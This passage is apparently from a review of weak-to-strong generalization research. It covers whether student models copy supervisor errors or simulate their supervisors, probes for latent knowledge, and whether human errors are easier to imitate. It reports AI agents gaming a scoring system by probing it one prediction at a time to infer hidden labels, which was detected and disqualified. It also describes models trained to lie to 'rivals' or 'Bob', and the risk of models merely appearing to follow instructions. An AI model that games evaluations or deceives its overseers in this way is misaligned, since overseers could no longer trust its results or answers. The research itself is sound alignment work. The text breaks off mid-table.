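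In a second experiment, they finetuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on political writing with a progressive or conservative slant, and tested it with a label for unbiased writing. An AI grader judged 64.8% of its paired responses even-handed, compared with 49.8% after ordinary finetuning. The original model scored 82.0%, so the method prevented a little under half of the drop caused by ordinary finetuning.

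Neither experiment used labels from a weaker model. Someone also has to describe accurately how each piece of feedback is faulty, which is impossible for errors the supervisor doesn't notice. A weak-to-strong version could train a student on labels from several supervisors of known accuracy and then ask it for the labels a perfect supervisor would give. Harris and colleagues have not tested this.

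### Methods found by AI agents

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that AI agents had found methods with far higher PGR than earlier ones. The full account is *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat supervised Qwen3-4B-Base on picking the better of two chatbot responses. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel and sharing their findings, reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

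The paper describes five of the agents' methods in detail:

| PGR | What the method does with the weak labels |
|---|---|
| 0.93 | Favours labels that agree with a truth-like pattern in the student's internal state, then rewards the student for giving consistent answers when the two responses swap places |
| 0.78 | Replaces each label with an estimate that combines the supervisor's answer and the student's |
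| 0.75 | Trains only on the half of the labels that best fit how the student's internal state groups examples |
| 0.68 | Trains first on the labels the supervisor is surest of, then on all of them with smaller steps |
| 0.62 | Moves labels towards 0.5 on examples where a trial run learned least |

All five methods reduce the influence of some weak labels, which would reduce copying if those labels tend to be wrong. But Wen and colleagues don't report agreement or error agreement, so we can't tell from their results whether copying fell. Some steps could raise accuracy without reducing copying. For example, the method that scored 0.93 combines 16 training runs, which removes random mistakes. The method that scored 0.75 might even keep systematic errors, because wrong labels that follow a pattern the student can represent would fit its internal state well.

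A PGR near 1 does limit how much copying can remain. In the earlier example with 1,000 test items, the ceiling model made 120 errors, 90 of which were among the supervisor's 300. A student with the same accuracy would also make 120 errors. Even if all of them were among the supervisor's errors, the student's error agreement would be 40%, compared with 30% for the ceiling model.

Correct answers also influenced the search, although the agents could not see the labels. The agents could submit predictions for scoring without limit, so they could choose methods and random seeds by their test results. Some changed one prediction at a time and inferred the correct label from the change in score. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified entries that cheated. Transfer to tasks that played no part in the search is a better check of the methods. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics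 and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the human result. Another reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code.

The researchers also trained Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, with the method that had scored 0.78, using Anthropic's production training systems. The gain was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The announcement calls this method the agents' most effective, but the full account shows that others scored higher.

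The method's use of Bayes' rule helps explain the failure. Suppose the student initially gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and the supervisor answers "no". If the supervisor says "no" in 40% of cases where the truth is yes and 70% where it is no, the new label is

0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.70

and the student trains on "yes" despite its supervisor. If the student starts at 0.5, the new label is about 0.36, a softened version of the supervisor's answer. On the production data, Wen and colleagues found that the base model's own preferences were too weak to correct many labels. They had asked it only for an immediate choice between two responses, and suspect that letting it reason first might have drawn out more of what it knew.

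## Whether copied errors show that the student simulates its supervisor

Agreement and PGR are based on a student's answers, not on how it arrives at them. A student that repeats its supervisor's mistake may be predicting what the supervisor would say, as a human simulator does, or it may have reached the same wrong answer another way. Burns and colleagues are concerned with the first possibility, but their agreement measure counts every shared error, whatever its cause.

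### Three routes to one wrong answer

The earlier question-answer pair gives the mitochondrion as the organelle where photosynthesis takes place. The supervisor wrongly labels this answer correct, and after training the student does too.

This could be a case of shared difficulty. The student may confuse the two organelles that deal with energy, in which case it would have accepted the mitochondrion even without training on weak labels.

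The student could also copy errors by learning the same cue its supervisor uses. Suppose the supervisor tends to accept any answer that often appears in the same passages as the question's main words, as "mitochondrion" does with "photosynthesis". After thousands of such labels, the student accepts such answers too, without needing any information about who produced the labels.

The student could instead be simulating its supervisor. It would represent the supervisor as a labeler with particular habits, predict that this labeler would accept the mitochondrion, and give that prediction as its own answer. The student might also work out that the right answer is the chloroplast, but it could predict the supervisor's label without doing so.

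A student that copies errors is a human simulator in Christiano and colleagues' sense only if it simulates its supervisor. This distinction matters most on unfamiliar questions. Suppose the supervisor also misreads questions containing "not", and none of the training questions contain the word. A student that relies on related words would not learn this mistake from the labels. A simulator could still reproduce it by using what it learned in pretraining about how small models fail.

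Burns and colleagues distinguish honesty (reporting what one believes) from truthfulness (reporting what is true). A student that errs because a question is too hard for it is honest but mistaken. A student that simulates its supervisor isn't honest, even when the supervisor is right. The student with the cue is harder to classify, because training may have changed what it believes or only what it outputs.

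Even near-total copying doesn't show whether the student simulates its supervisor. PGR fell to almost zero when the prompt stated the supervisor's verdict, but a student can repeat a stated verdict without modelling the supervisor. Demski compares imitation to pupils who learn to "guess the teacher's password", and notes that this doesn't always seem to require a large gap in ability. Pupils can do it by remembering which phrases earn marks, without working out what the teacher thinks.

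### Changing the supervisor and the cue

Subtracting the strong ceiling's error agreement removes much of the shared difficulty, but it leaves cues and simulation mixed together. Several tests could help separate them:

| Test | Shared difficulty | Shared cue | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on an equally accurate supervisor with different errors | The error stays | The error goes if the new supervisor doesn't follow the cue | The error goes if the new supervisor gets the item right |
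| Use items that have the cue but that the supervisor gets right | No consistent effect | The student errs | The student is right |
| Use items that lack the cue but that the supervisor gets wrong | The student errs if the item is hard for it | The student is usually right | The student errs |
| Ask the student what the supervisor would say | Poor prediction of the supervisor's errors | Good prediction only where the cue is present | Good prediction of many kinds of error |
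| Probe the student's internal state | Little or no sign of the right answer | The right answer may be present | The supervisor's answer is present as something distinct from the truth |

The simplest test is to change the supervisor and see whether the student's errors change too, but such a change doesn't by itself show that the student simulates its supervisor. In the example from Li and Cai where the right answer is ½u + v, a student trained by a supervisor that predicts 2u + z + v learns 2u + z, and a student trained by one that predicts −2u + z − v learns −2u + z. The error on u changes with the supervisor, even though the student is too simple to represent a supervisor.

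The same example shows that an error can persist across supervisors and still come from their labels. Both students give z a weight of 1 instead of the correct 0 because both supervisors made that mistake. A student trained on correct labels would not make it. Researchers therefore need the strong ceiling as well as a second supervisor before they can attribute a persistent error to difficulty.

A more informative test separates the cue from the supervisor's answer. Researchers could replace "mitochondrion" with "femur", which is just as wrong but has little to do with photosynthesis, and run the supervisor again on the edited pair. If the supervisor still accepts the answer but the student now rejects it, the student was following the related word. If the student keeps matching the supervisor's answers over many such edits, in both directions, simulation becomes more plausible. Small models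 take little compute to query, so experimenters can find as many of these items as they need.

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) applies a related test to hallucinations. It treats some of them as cases where a misleading keyword outweighs the right one, even though the model still has the knowledge associated with the right one. The test removes the influential keyword and checks whether the correct answer returns. It then disturbs the remaining keyword, which should have a strong effect because the recovered answer depends on it. If the model's original answer was correct, removing its keyword makes the model less certain but need not bring out a strong competitor. The paper predicts that the signal will weaken as the model's knowledge becomes less reliable, as it should if the test is to distinguish the effect of a cue from plain difficulty.

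A student that passes every behavioural test for simulation might still be using a long list of cues. If the list predicts everything the supervisor does on the tested inputs, a student using it will give the same outputs there as one that simulates the supervisor. The two could then differ only in their internal workings or in their behaviour on new kinds of error.

### Asking for the truth and for the supervisor's answer

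A student that gives a wrong label may still answer the underlying question correctly when asked directly. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) uses direct questions of this kind to test models that have to choose between a correct candidate and a distractor. For each item, the model also answers two separate questions, one on the fact that rules out the distractor and one on the fact that fits the correct candidate.

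A configuration called Claude-low got both facts right on 76.34% of items but chose wrongly on 18.99% of those, and these cases made up 60.66% of its errors. These figures imply an error rate of about 40% on the remaining items, so knowing the facts made errors much less likely but did not prevent them. Not knowing either fact explained at most 5.50% of errors. The test involved no weak supervisor, so it is evidence only that models often have the relevant knowledge when they answer wrongly. This is a reason not to treat every error that a student shares with its supervisor as a gap in what the student knows.

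The test is awkward to run on the original students because their output layer gives only two labels. Researchers would have to train a student that can still answer in words. Even then, a correct answer would be more informative than a wrong one. Answering "chloroplast" when asked where photosynthesis takes place would show that the student had the knowledge, but answering "mitochondrion" could mean either that it lacked the knowledge or that it was simulating a person's answer to the new question too.

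Some researchers have tried to elicit hidden knowledge without relying on the model's ordinary answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to report what the model knows, in the hope that this persona can use internal states that an external decoder would have to interpret. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe a secret word without stating it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt, but they recovered it both with methods that used only the model's outputs and with methods that inspected its internal states. However, their model was trained to conceal a specific word, and a student that repeats weak labels may have no such definite hidden knowledge to recover.

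Being able to predict the supervisor could help the student correct the supervisor's errors. One proposal from forum discussion of the original experiments is for the student to predict both the weak label and the true answer. It might learn, for example, that flattery raises a response's rating without making the response better, and correct for that. It could also pick new cases that would reveal what kind of mistake the supervisor makes and that look simple enough for the supervisor to label reliably. Another reader pointed out that if the designers rely on the student's own tendencies to correct systematic mistakes, a student that gets better at learning how its supervisor generalises will at first do worse. It will improve again only once it has also learned when to override the supervisor.

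### What probes find after training on weak labels

Burns and colleagues looked inside their students with linear probes. They trained these probes on correct labels, using the model's internal state just before its output layer. The results below are averages over a subset of the language tasks:

| What the researchers did with the strong model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probed the base model | 72% |
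| Finetuned it on weak labels, then probed it | 78% |
| Finetuned the whole model on correct labels | 82% |

Finetuning on the supervisor's partly wrong labels closed 60% of the gap between the first and last rows, a gain of 6 points. Both probes learned from correct labels, so the gain cannot come from the probes' labels. Finetuning made the right answers easier to read from the student's internal state.

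The probe's 78% accuracy was also noticeably higher than that of the student's own answers after ordinary weak-to-strong finetuning. Suppose those answers were 73% accurate on 1,000 questions. The student would then be wrong on 270 and the probe on 220, so the probe would be right on at least 50 questions that the student got wrong. The student must therefore retain some knowledge that its wrong answers don't reflect. But an average over all questions can't show how many of those wrong answers were copied from the supervisor. Researchers would have to measure the probe's accuracy on the supervisor errors that the student repeats and the strong ceiling avoids.

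Burns and colleagues relate the result to work by Kirichenko and colleagues on misleading cues in images. In that work, models finetuned on biased labels gave very biased outputs, but a new linear layer could still recover the intended categories well. This supports the idea that copying often changes the output more than the underlying representation. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* reports the related hypothesis that training makes concepts from pretraining more salient. Elicitation of this kind is one way the rise from 72% to 78% could happen.

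The student may not "really know" every answer the probe gets right. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found that probes could often recover the correct result of a calculation when the model's own output was wrong, but they were highly accurate only in deeper layers. This suggests that the probes weren't doing the arithmetic themselves, since they should then have succeeded wherever the numbers to be combined were available. Even so, the paper favors the explanation that the probes refine partial, noisy information over the explanation that they read off a clean answer. The same may be true of weak-to-strong students. A student could contain some evidence for the chloroplast and more for the mitochondrion, and a probe trained on correct labels would learn to weigh the two differently.

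Finding the right answer in a student's internal state doesn't show that the student simulates its supervisor. A student that copies errors by following a cue can also hold the right answer there, and a student can simulate its supervisor without holding it. Probing for the supervisor's answer is a more direct test, but any student that copies well will contain that answer somewhere near its output. The probe would be informative only if it found the supervisor's answer represented separately from both the right answer and the student's own output, and if changing that representation changed the output.

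Some evidence suggests that language models can represent what someone else would believe. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) studied models playing characters from other eras. A probe that separated falsehoods people of the era believed from other falsehoods used a direction nearly perpendicular to the truth direction. Both groups were false, so truth could not explain the difference. A weak-to-strong version of this test could compare wrong answers that the supervisor accepts with wrong answers that it rejects. According to the paper, its truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is, and a probe for the supervisor could have the same problem.

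### Models trained to make errors on cue

In ordinary weak-to-strong experiments, researchers don't know what a student represents when it repeats an error. Mallen and colleagues knew more about the models they built for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). Across 12 datasets, they finetuned 96 "quirky" models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. Bob's errors followed rules. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, for example, the rule was based on negation words. Each model therefore had to be able to give both the right answer and Bob's answer to the same question.

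The researchers then tested whether probes could find the right answer while the model was giving Bob's. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUC (where 0.5 is chance) between truthful and untruthful prompts. For example, if the model's outputs scored 0.95 with Alice and 0.35 with Bob, an 89% recovery would raise the score on Bob's prompts to about 0.88. Recovery was 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe. Probes worked best in the middle layers. In the late layers, they sometimes matched the model's output instead of the right answer.

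This is good evidence that a model can keep the right answer while systematically giving a wrong one. It is weaker evidence about weak-to-strong students, because Alice's prompts, which were half of the design, rewarded correct answers throughout training, whereas a weak-to-strong student sees only its supervisor's labels. The name also indicated when to apply the faulty rule, so a model could use it as a simple switch without representing Bob as someone who gets things wrong.

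In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) finetuned two copies of each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, one only on correct answers and the other only on plausible wrong ones. In four of the five models, a probe could distinguish the two copies' internal states almost perfectly within the first few layers. But finetuning itself was also detectable, whether the answers were correct or wrong, with an AUC of about 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer. When she reworded the questions, the direction that had separated the copies did little better than chance. Shifting the models' internal states along that direction gave no reliable evidence that it affected their answers.

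Zolfaghari's results are mainly a warning about method. A clear internal difference between a student trained on weak labels and one trained on correct labels could reflect the training itself rather than stored knowledge of the truth or a model of the supervisor. She does not claim that the models trained on wrong answers still knew the right ones, and her probes did not test this.

### A probe that cannot tell truth from the expected answer

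Probes can also fail because of the examples used to train them. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user is either an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one. On ally prompts, the true bit is always the answer the model should give, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing, so a probe trained only on those prompts could be detecting either.

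Rival prompts can distinguish a probe that detects the truth from one that detects the expected answer. Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing the game until it lied on every rival prompt in the test. At the final layer, the probe trained on ally prompts had an AUC of 0.006 for the truth, so it ranked almost every pair of cases the wrong way round. It detected the expected answer instead, with an AUC of 0.994. A probe trained on both kinds of prompt scored 1.000 for the truth on the same internal states, so the first probe's failure doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

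The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so part of its advantage could come from the extra data. And because the prompt stated the bit, the probe may have been reading information copied from the prompt. None of the models tested deceived reliably when they had to infer the bit. The experiment still shows that a low score doesn't mean the model has lost the information about what is true.

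A researcher who retrains a probe at each stage of a student's training could also mistake a change in the probe for a change in the student. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 variants of the system prompt without changing its weights. Probes retrained for each variant had AUCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival prompts, while a single fixed probe had AUCs from 0.875 to 1.000. Retraining therefore made what the model represented appear to vary much more than it did with the fixed probe. On one variant, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe scored 0.986 on the same trials, although both were perfect on ally prompts.

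Burns and colleagues trained their probes on correct labels, including labels for questions that the supervisor got wrong. If a supervisor is 70% accurate, its answer differs from the truth on 30% of the probe's training examples, so training favors a probe that distinguishes the two. People overseeing a system they don't understand would have no such examples, because they could label only the cases they can judge, where their answers match the truth. A probe trained on their labels might learn to report the truth (a direct translator) or to predict what people would say (a human simulator), just as the model itself might.

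Aliasing doesn't always lead a probe to the wrong reading. In two of Jayabahu's other models, which gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, probes trained only on ally prompts still tracked the truth, with AUCs of 0.815 and 0.969. Several probes that failed at the final layer were perfect at earlier layers, and Mallen and colleagues similarly found middle layers more reliable than late ones. Choosing an earlier layer may therefore help, but checking that choice requires examples on which the supervisor is wrong.

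### When copying a preference is what people want

One reader in the forum discussion objected to treating copying as a failure when the labels express preferences. To this reader, it would seem good for a very capable model trained on people's preferences to adopt them as they are. A model that treated them as a flawed version of some other, "correct" set and followed that set instead seemed much more worrying.

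Whether a student is right to copy a label depends on whether the supervisor understands the case. If someone prefers a holiday by the sea to one in the mountains, the model has no further fact to discover, and copying the preference is right. But suppose that person chooses the tidier of two programs without noticing that it deletes their files. The label then favors a program that does something they didn't want. A practical test is whether they would change the label once someone explained what the program does. If they would, a student that copies the label has learned a mistake about the program rather than a value.

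The reader accepted that this case is different but doubted that anyone would train a model this way. People choosing between two options they could not understand would be choosing more or less at random, and would notice. They could instead teach a capable model to follow instructions on tasks they do understand, then tell it to do a good job and not hurt anyone. The natural lesson would be to follow instructions on all tasks, including superhuman ones.

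People who know they are guessing may be the easier problem, since random errors tend to average out. The person who picked the file-deleting program was confident, and everyone fooled by tidy code would make the same mistake, so those errors would not average out. A model trained on instructions could also learn either to do what the instruction says or to do what looks to people like following it, because both earn the same reward whenever people can judge the result. Burns and colleagues therefore list instruction following among the abilities they would want to elicit, as a judgement about whether a behaviour faithfully does what the user asked.

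The reward modelling experiment cannot settle the dispute. The small supervisor was predicting human labellers' preferences and had none of its own for the student to respect, so all its mistakes were about what the labellers preferred. The experiment also doesn't show whether the supervisor misjudged what the labellers valued or failed to understand the responses. A closer test would use supervisors who want the same thing as the person being served but have less information, such as reviewers who can read only part of a program. The student could then adopt the reviewers' aim and still be wrong to copy their verdicts.

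## Whether human errors are easier to imitate than weak-model errors

A student can simulate its supervisor only if it can predict what the supervisor would say. Burns and colleagues raise the concern that pretraining makes people easier to predict than small models. They call this imitation saliency and list it as one of two main differences between their experiments and human oversight of superhuman models.

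### The argument and its premises

The argument needs three premises:

1. Pretraining on human text teaches a model to predict what people think and say, including their mistakes.
2. Pretraining does not teach it to predict the outputs of small models.
3. A student copies an error more readily if it can already predict that error.

If all three are true, a future model trained on human labels will copy more errors than today's students copy from small models, and current PGR figures are too optimistic. Burns and colleagues say only that the difference may inflate their results.

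The best-supported claim is that students copy predictable errors more readily. PGR fell almost to zero when the prompt stated the supervisor's verdict, and students learned errors based on prompt length faster than a small model's own errors. But in both cases the student could predict the error from the prompt. Burns and colleagues did not vary how familiar pretraining had made the student with its supervisor. In the earlier Bayesian example, more familiarity would shrink the simulator's handicap, so the student would start copying after fewer labels.

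One of their experiments used students without any such familiarity. AlexNet, an early image classifier, labeled 40,000 photographs, and the students were linear classifiers on top of DINO models, which had been pretrained on images without human labels or AlexNet's outputs. AlexNet was 56.6% accurate. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7% (a PGR of 0.58), and a stronger one reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9% (a PGR of 0.42). A student can therefore fall well short of its ceiling even when pretraining has taught it nothing about its supervisor, although some of the shortfall may come from general damage rather than from copying AlexNet's errors.

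### Mistakes that people and models both make

Models often make the same mistakes as people without being told to imitate them. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenarios, each with a blank and two ways to fill it. In one, a bowl of soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. The right answer is "colder" because the soup isn't on the stove, but both people and models often get it wrong.

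People were 71% accurate overall. Across 22 combinations of topic and question format, their accuracy correlated at 0.89 with the answers of gemma-4-12b, the model that fit them best. The match on individual questions was only moderate, but it remained after the researchers accounted for how common the wording was. When they disturbed neurons in the models, neurons sensitive to a scenario's particular content mattered more for the match with people than those sensitive to its abstract structure.

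The models in this experiment gave their own answers rather than predicting people's, so their errors show that they found the same questions hard, not that they can predict human errors. The resemblance weakened among the most capable models. DeepSeek-R1 (90% accurate) and GPT-5.2 (87%) matched people's answers less well than gemma-4-12b (61%). A very capable student may therefore share few human errors at first, but it could still learn to predict them.

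*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) tries to distinguish human errors from model errors on puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). In each puzzle, a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule, and the solver applies it to a new grid. For each wrong answer, a language model proposed small edits to a program that solves the puzzle, and the researchers kept the edited programs that reproduced the mistake. They then trained classifiers to predict from these programs whether a person or a model had made the error.

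| Models compared with people | AUC (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|
| All four configurations pooled | 0.65–0.69 |
| The two less accurate than people | 0.68–0.77 |
| The two more accurate than people | 0.57–0.63 |

The classifiers could not reliably distinguish people from the more accurate models. They used only simple counts of the operations in each program, so they may have missed subtler differences. The less accurate models are the better comparison for weak-to-strong research because they are closer to a weak supervisor. Their errors were easier to distinguish from human ones.

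People and models also failed on different puzzles. Their success rates on individual puzzles had a correlation of only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between model configurations. Three of the four configurations were the same model at different levels of reasoning effort, which probably raises the correlations between configurations. Burns and colleagues similarly warn that chess puzzles that are easy for people can be hard for models. To copy a supervisor's errors, a student has to predict both which questions the supervisor gets wrong and what the mistakes look like, and models seem better at predicting what the mistakes look like.

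### Producing human errors on request

A model that rarely makes human mistakes might still produce them when asked. *Learning to Make Mistakes* (Ross and Andreas, 2025) tested this on four-option school mathematics questions. Experts had written many of the wrong options to match particular misconceptions, such as the belief that the range of a list of numbers is its largest number. The model read a description of a misconception and had to choose the answer that a pupil who held it would give.

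| Model | Solves the problem | Chooses the answer that fits the misconception |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 69.4% | 40.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 74.1% | 40.6% |
| GPT-4o | 85.0% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.4% | 66.3% |

GPT-4.1 chose the wrong option a third of the time even though the prompt described the misconception. But the more capable models did much better than the weaker ones, which supports the idea that future models will predict human mistakes well.

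Ross and Andreas also developed a training method, MISTAKE, that needs no examples of human errors. A model proposes a wrong answer, infers a misconception that could explain it, and simulates a pupil with that misconception. If the simulated pupil gives the original wrong answer, the example gets more weight in training. Training this way raised Llama's accuracy at simulating pupils from 40.8% to 44.4%. When used only as a filter, the check raised the share of Llama's invented wrong answers that matched an expert's from 22.6% to 37.1%, and GPT-4.1's share from 44.7% to 49.0%.

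A student model trained on human labels would have to infer the misconceptions behind them. When Ross and Andreas gave GPT-4.1 one wrong answer and asked for the misconception behind it, it scored 0.271, where 1 means the right misconception always comes first in a ranked list and 0.25 means it always comes fourth. The list had 2,587 entries, so this is far better than chance. Thousands of labels would also give the student more evidence about a labeler than one answer does. The test's main limitation is that experts wrote the wrong options, so it measures how well models predict what teachers expect pupils to get wrong.

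In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked five models to write programs containing one plausible logical error for each of 37 beginners' problems. They compared these with 74,080 different faulty programs written by university students, counting the edits needed to turn each generated program's structure into that of the most similar student program. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 16 to 25 edits, depending on the prompt, but GPT-5 averaged 81 to 101, so greater capability didn't guarantee more realistic errors.

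The generated errors were less like the students' errors on problems that took students more attempts. The researchers did not adjust for program length, and harder problems may need longer programs, which alone would raise the number of edits. Still, the trend suggests that models are worst at predicting human errors on the tasks where people struggle most, which are also the tasks where human labels would be least reliable.

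Two of the researchers also judged programs without knowing their source. They took 83.7% of the 196 programs by Claude Sonnet 4 for students' work. The study gives no matching figure for the real students' programs, so the two may have answered "human" most of the time. They rated the generated errors as more plausible than the real ones, 4.27 to 3.78 on a five-point scale, apparently because the model's errors were tidier. Faulty conditions made up 46.4% of the model's errors but 24.9% of the students'. Errors that fit no single category, including programs with several faults, made up 7.1% of the model's and 28.3% of the students'. The model was told to include exactly one error, which probably explains part of this difference.

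*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) reports that models asked to act as weaker students have trouble suppressing what they know. Larger models also agreed more with one another about which questions are hard, while diverging from real students. But the study used only prompts, without examples of student errors or finetuning. Keramati and colleagues cite earlier work by MacNeil and colleagues in which models produced a realistic mix of bugs when the prompt described common errors and their frequencies. The thousands of labels a strong model receives in weak-to-strong training could provide the same kind of information. Poor results from prompting are therefore weak evidence that a trained model could not learn to predict human errors.

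### People in general and one labeler

Most of this evidence concerns typical human errors. A mistake counts as realistic if some student made it, or if an expert thinks students make it. Copying a particular supervisor, however, requires predicting that supervisor's answers. If a person mislabels 200 of 1,000 questions, and most people would make 140 of those mistakes, a student model that has learned only typical human errors cannot predict the other 60. It may also make typical mistakes that this person avoided.

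Social scientists have tried to predict individuals' responses by giving a model one person's interview or earlier survey answers. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. Since people do not always answer a question the same way twice, some researchers divide the model's accuracy by the rate at which people repeat their own answers. Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,000 people and reached 85% by this measure on a large social survey. Toubia and colleagues reached 88% on experiments in behavioural economics.

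These scores may depend heavily on knowledge of people in general. Suppose people repeat 80% of their answers and the model predicts 68% of them, for a score of 85% (68/80). If the most popular answer is right 60% of the time, always giving it would score 75% without any information about the individual. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found this problem with personality questionnaires. When models received text written by the person, their predictions mostly stayed close to what they would predict for anyone. GPT-4 did better, but only for some traits.

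Hullman and colleagues also describe errors in how models predict people's behavior in general. In a comparison with 156 published experiments, models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant among people, and tended to exaggerate effect sizes. A student that relied on such predictions would copy an exaggerated version of human error. Researchers could detect this by testing the student on questions that most people get wrong but its supervisor got right.

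### Wrong human labels in the prompt

A capable model does not necessarily repeat a human label, even when the label is in its prompt. In *Humans Hallucinate Too*, Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked models to label the emotions or moral values expressed in short texts. The prompt contained several labeled examples, including the text the model had to label. The model could match that label by copying it, but its instructions were to do the task.

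On tweets labeled for emotion, the more capable models usually repeated the dataset's own label when it was in the prompt. When the researchers substituted a random label, GPT-3.5, a small version of GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 copied it much less often. Their answers were closer to the original human label, which they had not seen, than to the random one. Smaller models copied random labels more often.

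Random labels are a poor substitute for human mistakes, so the researchers also had people judge some of the dataset's labels. The judges found the label reasonable in 25 of 30 cases where GPT-4 had repeated it, but in only 4 of 30 where GPT-4 had given a different answer. The sample is small and the judges were colleagues of the researchers, but the results suggest that GPT-4 departed mainly from labels that were mistaken.

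The more capable models copied bad labels less, but this doesn't necessarily count against the imitation-saliency argument, because nothing in the experiment rewarded copying. When finetuning did reward repeating a verdict stated in the prompt, students learned to do so almost perfectly. Evidently, a model that knows what a labeler said will repeat it only if training also favours doing so.

*Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) reports that pretrained models had lower losses on real human labeling errors than on artificial ones, which is some evidence that they treat human errors as plausible labels. This could be because the models had learned how people err, or because people make mistakes on ambiguous texts where a wrong label is nearly right. The comparison did not include a weak model's errors.

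### Whether small models are still unfamiliar

Burns and colleagues published their argument in 2023, when most pretraining text came from people. Newer models also learn from much text written by language models, both on the web and in datasets developers generate for training. The premise that pretraining teaches nothing about how models behave is therefore weaker now.

This text may still reveal little about a typical weak supervisor. Much of it comes from chatbots, and developers try to filter out their bad answers. A small model finetuned to mark science answers right or wrong produces only probabilities, which rarely end up in pretraining data. A student could have learned a chatbot's style and common mistakes without being able to predict which questions this small classifier gets wrong. Including the supervisor's own text in pretraining, as Demski suggests, would test the premise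 more directly.

Models share some errors, and Goel and colleagues found that this overlap increases with accuracy. A student could therefore also use its own uncertainty to predict a small model's errors, since questions that it finds fairly hard are probably too hard for its supervisor. The ARC results suggest that this would work better for predicting models than for predicting people, because models agreed more closely with one another about which puzzles were hard. A student might then predict where a small model fails without having read any model-written text.

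But this advantage leads to more copying only if the student can also predict its supervisor's mistakes on questions that it could answer correctly.

### What makes a supervisor easy to imitate

Familiarity is only one of several things that make a supervisor predictable, and some of the others favour weak models:

| Feature | Whose errors it makes easier to imitate |
|---|---|
| Familiarity from pretraining | Probably people's, though less clearly than in 2023 |
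| Consistency | A weak model's |
| Few random slips | A weak model's |
| A single labeler | Usually a weak model's |
| A majority vote among many labelers | People's, if they share misconceptions |
| Errors that follow simple rules | Neither clearly |

A finetuned model gives the same answer every time it sees the same question, unless researchers sample its answers at random, while people sometimes change theirs. Studdiford and Lupyan showed a second group of 70 people some of the questions again, and accuracy on the two occasions correlated at 0.60. Many participants repeated and even justified their mistakes, so the errors were not mostly random slips, but they were less consistent than a fixed model's would be.

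Random slips limit how many of a person's errors a student can copy. If 50 of a person's 200 labeling errors are slips, a student that learned all of that person's habits could predict only the other 150. If a deterministic small model had made the 200 errors, all of them would be predictable in principle, though the student might not be able to learn the pattern.

Using many labelers can reverse this advantage. Suppose five people answer each yes-or-no question and researchers keep the majority answer. If each person slips independently on 10% of questions, slips make the majority wrong on only about 0.9% of them. If each person has an 80% chance of sharing a certain misconception, the majority is wrong on about 94% of the questions it affects. Voting therefore removes most of the errors that a student couldn't have copied and makes the shared ones more consistent. The combined labels could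 have fewer errors than any one person's labels, but a student could copy a larger share of them.

Voting can also produce a label that does not reflect any one person's view. In experiments by Chochlakis and colleagues, models repeated individual annotators' labels more often than combined ones, perhaps because each individual label came from one coherent point of view. On a separate dataset about slurs, the models also adjusted to whether the labels assumed that the writer belonged to the group concerned. No prompt stated this assumption, so the models had to infer it from a few labeled examples. This is some of the best evidence here that models can pick up a labeler's rule from the labels themselves.

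Simple rules do not clearly explain human errors better than model errors. In the ARC experiments by LeGris and colleagues, edited programs reproduced 52.5% of people's wrong answers on one set of puzzles and 51.5 to 62.8% of the models'. Both people and models tended to follow rules simpler than the correct one, and less accurate models simplified more. This simplification might make a weak model's errors easy to copy, but less accurate models also made more errors that fit none of the researchers' categories. Each puzzle also has its own rule, so a simple mistake on one may not help a student predict a mistake on the next.

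### Human and model labels for the same sentences

The closest existing comparison is *NoiseBench* (Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024), which trains the same model separately on human and machine labels of the same text. The task is named entity recognition, which means marking names in a text and classifying each as a person, place, organisation or something else. *NoiseBench* has several sets of labels for 5,885 sentences from news articles, including labels by crowd workers and by GPT-3.5. Each set also has a simulated version that confuses the same categories at the same rates but puts the errors on random words.

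Their score is F1, which combines the share of marked names that are right with the share of true names that the labels include. The student was XLM-RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model, which scored 94.0 after training on clean labels. The last two columns apply the PGR formula to their scores, with the labels themselves in the supervisor's place:

| Source of labels | F1 of labels | F1 of student | Gap recovered, real errors | Gap recovered, simulated errors |
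|---|---|---|---|---|
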